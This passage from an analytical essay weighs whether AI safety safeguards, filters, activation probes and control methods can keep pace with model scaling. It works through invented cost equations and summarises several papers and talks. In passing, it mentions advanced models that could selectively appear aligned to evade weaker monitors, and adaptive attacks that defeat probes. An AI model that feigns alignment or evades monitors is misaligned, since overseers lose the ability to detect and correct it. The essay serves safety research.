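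Nobody has measured how many capabilities a doubling adds. The assumption that each combination needs its own correction is also probably too pessimistic. FAR.AI searched through combinations of known attacks and found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the models' developers are unlikely to have trained against every combination separately.

*Jailbroken* proposes "safety-capability parity" as the remedy, meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter can't flag disguised content that it can't decode. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk Noam Brown gave on his behalf, Stephen McAleer similarly argues that monitoring by simpler models is inadequate because an advanced model could selectively appear aligned.

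However, a filter can match the model's understanding with less compute by reading the model's own activations. If the model has to decode a request before it can answer, its activations should contain some trace of the decoded request while it works. A probe can use that trace with almost no extra compute, and Wu and Wei's probes became more accurate on larger models. Ball and colleagues' conclusion does not exclude such probes, since it rules out only filters that are external to the model's architecture and weights.

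No theorem guarantees that a simple probe will find the trace, though. The model may represent the request in a form that the probe's training labels didn't cover. Kramár and colleagues' techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A probe also can't detect a danger that the model hasn't inferred. If a business plan does harm only through consequences that nobody foresaw, the activations may contain nothing to detect.

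### Why small models can understate later growth

Two propositions in Canale's preprint concern model size directly. The first applies when the total cost is a sum of power laws, for example one for each kind of risk. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total at any size is an average of the exponents, weighted by each term's share of the cost at that size. As the model grows, the term with the largest exponent gains share, so the slope rises towards that exponent. A straight line fitted to small models therefore underestimates the cost for larger ones.

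As an invented example, suppose that two corrections together cost

99·N^0.5 + N^1.5

where N is in billions of parameters. The second correction is 1% of the cost at 1 billion parameters. A developer who measures the cost at 1 and 10 billion parameters and draws a line through the two points gets an exponent of 0.54.

| Parameters | Actual cost | Cost predicted by the line | Slope at this size | Share of a budget of 1,000·N |
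|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 100 | 0.51 | 10% |
| 10 billion | 345 | 345 | 0.59 | 3.4% |
| 100 billion | 1,990 | 1,190 | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| 1 trillion | 34,800 | 4,100 | 1.41 | 3.5% |

At a trillion parameters, the actual cost is more than eight times the prediction. If the budget is proportional to N, the cost's share of it falls until the model reaches 99 billion parameters and then rises, so measurements on smaller models would all show the wrong trend. If the budget grew as N², the share would fall at every size, because both exponents are below 2.

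A term can also be missing from the measurements altogether. If nobody had detected the second risk, the developer would measure an exponent of exactly 0.5 and see no sign that anything was wrong. Canale treats the risks that a fit leaves out and the upward bend among those it includes as separate sources of error.

The proof is correct, but it applies only if every term is positive and keeps a fixed exponent. If a risk disappeared in larger models, the pattern would not hold, and a fit on small models could overstate later costs. The rising slopes in Canale's own measurements are consistent with a sum of power laws, but they could also have other causes, such as the last few errors being harder to correct.

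### When corrections use up capacity

Canale's second proposition adds the assumption that corrections accumulate. In this model, each correction permanently uses some of the model's capacity, and growth supplies more. If u is the share of capacity already used, φ the share that the next round of corrections needs and g the growth of the model in that round, then

new u = (u + φ) / (1 + g)

If u and φ are both 10% and size doubles (g = 1), u is still 10% after the round. The developer has run out once u exceeds 100%.

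If growth continues at a steady rate, the long-run outcome depends on the largest exponent among the risks that the developer corrects, not the average, because one fast-growing risk is enough to exhaust capacity even if all the others take a shrinking share of it. If the largest exponent is below 1, u falls towards zero. If it is above 1, capacity eventually runs out, however fast the model grows. If it is exactly 1 and there is only one risk, u settles at φ/g. In that case, if each round takes 5% of capacity, a developer who doubles the model each time ends up with 5% in use, while one who enlarges it by 4% each time runs out of capacity. Undetected risks use no capacity in this analysis, but they leave the AI model less safe than it appears.

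The two corrections from the earlier example show how long "eventually" can be. Suppose the model starts at 1 billion parameters with no capacity used, doubles in every round, and has a capacity budget of 1,000·N. The share in use reaches 6% after two doublings, falls to 2% after nine and is still only 10% after fifteen. It passes 100% at the 22nd doubling, when the model has more than 2 quadrillion parameters. The proposition is therefore correct in the limit but irrelevant to any model a developer is likely to build. A larger second term would make the share pass 100% sooner, so the starting level of each cost matters as well as its exponent.

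Canale proves that if the largest exponent is above 1, a developer trying to stay ahead by growing faster can keep any fixed share of capacity free only if its growth keeps accelerating. Since resources are finite, the developer would eventually have to stop growing, relax the safety target or find a better method.

Several assumptions behind this result are untested:

- Corrections may not use up capacity permanently. Developers largely retrain larger models, so the burden need not carry over from one to the next. The threshold of 1 survives without accumulation, because a fast-growing risk would eventually need more than the whole budget in a single round.
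- The costs of different corrections may not add up, because correcting one fault can reduce another.
- No measurement has yet shown a corrected risk whose exponent is clearly above 1.
- The budget may grow faster than N, which would raise the threshold above 1.

Each exponent also applies only to a particular method, so a developer who finds a better way to correct the fastest-growing risk would change the outcome. Canale does not offer the model as a forecast.

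### Choosing methods that improve with compute

The blog post *The Sweet Lesson* takes the opposing position, that developers can choose safety methods that improve with more compute. It bases this on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods able to use more computation tend to overtake those built on human expertise. If compute keeps getting cheaper, a safety method that can use it will improve along with the models.

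In the post's examples, more compute allows a model to reason for longer about written safety rules before it answers, and allows two models to debate for longer, which gives a judge more reason to trust the result. In AI control, which aims to limit harm from a model that may be untrustworthy, a longer contest between attacking and defending teams gives a more reliable estimate of the risk. The post also cites Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals and would estimate the danger of another system's actions more accurately with more compute.

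McAleer makes the stronger claim in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* that alignment needs techniques that scale with the compute used for reinforcement learning. He suggests debate as part of reinforcement learning, adversarial training in which models compete to produce and detect deception, and deliberately misaligned models for researchers to study. Brown told the audience that he disagreed with some of the material.

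A method can improve with compute and still take a growing share of the budget. Suppose that a method using compute C leaves a failure rate of

v + c·C^(−s)

where v is the rate that remains with unlimited compute, c sets the difficulty of the problem and s sets how quickly compute helps. Reaching a target rate ε then takes

C = (c/(ε − v))^(1/s)

If v is above the target, no amount of compute is enough. *The Sweet Lesson* therefore makes its own proposal conditional on the ideal limit of each procedure being safe. The post proposes that theorists study those limits and experimenters check whether real systems meet the theory's conditions. For a model that reasons about safety rules, theorists would ask whether training makes it apply the rules or only teaches it shortcuts.

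Even when the limit is safe, s may be too small. If v = 0, reducing the failure rate tenfold takes 100 times the compute when s is 0.5 and 10 billion times when s is 0.1. If c grows with model size as N^0.3, the scaling exponent of the cost is 0.3/s, which is 0.6 when s is 0.5 and 3 when s is 0.1. A developer would have to measure both how fast compute reduces failures and how fast the problem gets harder to know whether such a method keeps up.

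Whether RLHF benefits from extra compute depends on where the compute goes. A reader of the post replied that RLHF also improves with compute, citing Gao and colleagues' results on larger reward models. But training longer against a fixed reward model eventually leads to over-optimisation.

Ball and colleagues specifically object to the Scientist AI proposal. Their theorem on output filters implies that even a more powerful guardrail could miss some dangerous outputs. They also object that an equally capable guardrail could replace the untrusted model. That objection is weaker here, because a Scientist AI would only predict and explain, not carry out tasks. The developer would therefore pay to run both, and the guardrail's share of the total cost would stay roughly constant if the two grew together.

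A method that works in the limit may also arrive too late. Gleave considers it "far from obvious" whether the first models capable of serious, large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to relatively simple jailbreaks. He notes that roughly 10,000 papers on adversarial examples have not solved the problem, but also that more compute and data eventually solved other problems that over a decade of research had not.
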